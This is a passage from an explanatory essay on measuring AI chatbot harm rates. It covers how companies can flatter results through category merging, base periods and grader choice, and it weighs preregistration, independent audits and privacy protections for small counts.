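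A company can't justify a rise in harm just by showing that its users changed. If it enters a riskier market, it should have to defend that decision separately, with its forecast of the harm and evidence of where the new users came from. The report could list the dates of launches, advertising campaigns and price changes beside the mix index. A regulator that wants to limit harm shouldn't accept a good score on the behaviour index as meeting the limit.

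### Choosing the method after seeing the results

Every figure in the report depends on choices that a company could make after seeing the results. Suppose a company's results went the other way, from the second column of the table to the first. Its model got worse in all three categories, and its behaviour index is 1 / 0.783 = 1.277. The company then merges general writing with personal conversations, perhaps on the grounds that both involve advice. The harm rate in the merged category falls from 147 to 137.5 per 100,000, because personal conversations make up a smaller share of it. The behaviour index becomes 0.955, and the company can announce an improvement of more than 4%.

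A company could also make its results look better through its choice of base period. In the earlier three-period example, the behaviour index for period 2 was 1.440 against period 1 but only 1.116 against period 0, so a company could report a deterioration of 12% instead of 44%. It could also choose a base month in which the count was high by chance. If a monthly sample contains 122 harmful conversations on average, the highest of twelve months will have about 140. Measured against that month, an average month would show a fall of about 13% with no change in the model or its users.

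The choice of grader leaves a company at least as much room to influence the result. The grader that missed more of the new model's subtle failures made a true 27% rise in the harm rate look like a 15% fall. A team could make this mistake in good faith by trying several graders on the new data and keeping the one whose results looked most sensible. Four ways of grouping the traffic, three base periods and three graders give 36 versions of the index, and the company might be able to defend any of them.

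Publishing the choices before the period begins would prevent this. The document would need to specify the categories and the classifier that assigns them, the dates of the links, the rules for drawing the sample, and the grader's version and prompt. OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. But a company can still try several schemes on old data and pick a flattering one. It will also sometimes have a good reason to change the scheme, such as a new product. When it changes the scheme, it should publish one period's results under both the old and new versions.

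### What an auditor could check

An early commitment is of little use unless someone can confirm that the company kept it. Outside auditors could draw their own sample from the logs, have people relabel part of it, and re-run one of the cross rates. They could also look for conversations that the company had left out.

Adam's Law contains many of the necessary provisions. The auditor must be independent, the operator can't make payment depend on the result, and the lead auditor certifies the findings under penalty of perjury. Operators must provide the documentation that the auditor reasonably needs, though they may insist that the auditor reads it on their premises and takes no copies. This needn't prevent a recalculation, provided the auditor does it there.

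However, these audits examine whether an operator has adequate child-safety policies and follows them, so a company could pass without ever calculating a harm rate. For existing chatbots, the first audit is due by January 2029 and the next two years later, unless a riskier version requires one sooner. A company that reported quarterly could publish eight reports between those two audits. The public will see only a high-level summary posted by the operator. Audits of harm rates would have to be more frequent. The company would also have to keep its old models and samples of old prompts, which the law's rules on keeping documents may not cover.

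### The cost of protecting small groups

Keeping old prompts and publishing small counts both put privacy at risk. If a table showed three harmful conversations about self-harm among teenagers in one small country, somebody might be able to guess who the teenagers were. A common precaution is to hide any count below a threshold, such as ten. In the table above, this would remove the eight coding conversations in period 1, but readers could recover the number by subtracting the other two categories from the total of 155. The company would have to hide a second category, and nobody outside the company could then check the split.

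Merging categories distorts the behaviour index less if they have similar harm rates. Combining coding with general writing moves the index only from 0.783 to 0.800, whereas combining general writing with personal conversations moves it to 1.047 and makes an improvement look like a deterioration. The company should also choose the merger in advance, because it could otherwise cite privacy to justify the second one.

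The company could also add random noise to the published counts. If the noise had a standard deviation of five conversations per category, the interval for a behaviour index calculated from the noisy counts would widen from 0.62–1.00 to about 0.58–1.06, enough to make the evidence of improvement inconclusive. The company can avoid most of this loss of precision by calculating the indexes from the exact counts and letting an auditor confirm them, but outside researchers would still have only the noisy counts.

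None of these methods works well for a group that is small and much riskier than the rest, such as teenagers in crisis, because there is no similar category to merge it with. A company could publish that group's figures yearly instead of quarterly, so that three harmful conversations a quarter become twelve a year, enough to clear the threshold. The public might then learn of a deterioration many months late, so a regulator would need to see the quarterly figures in confidence.
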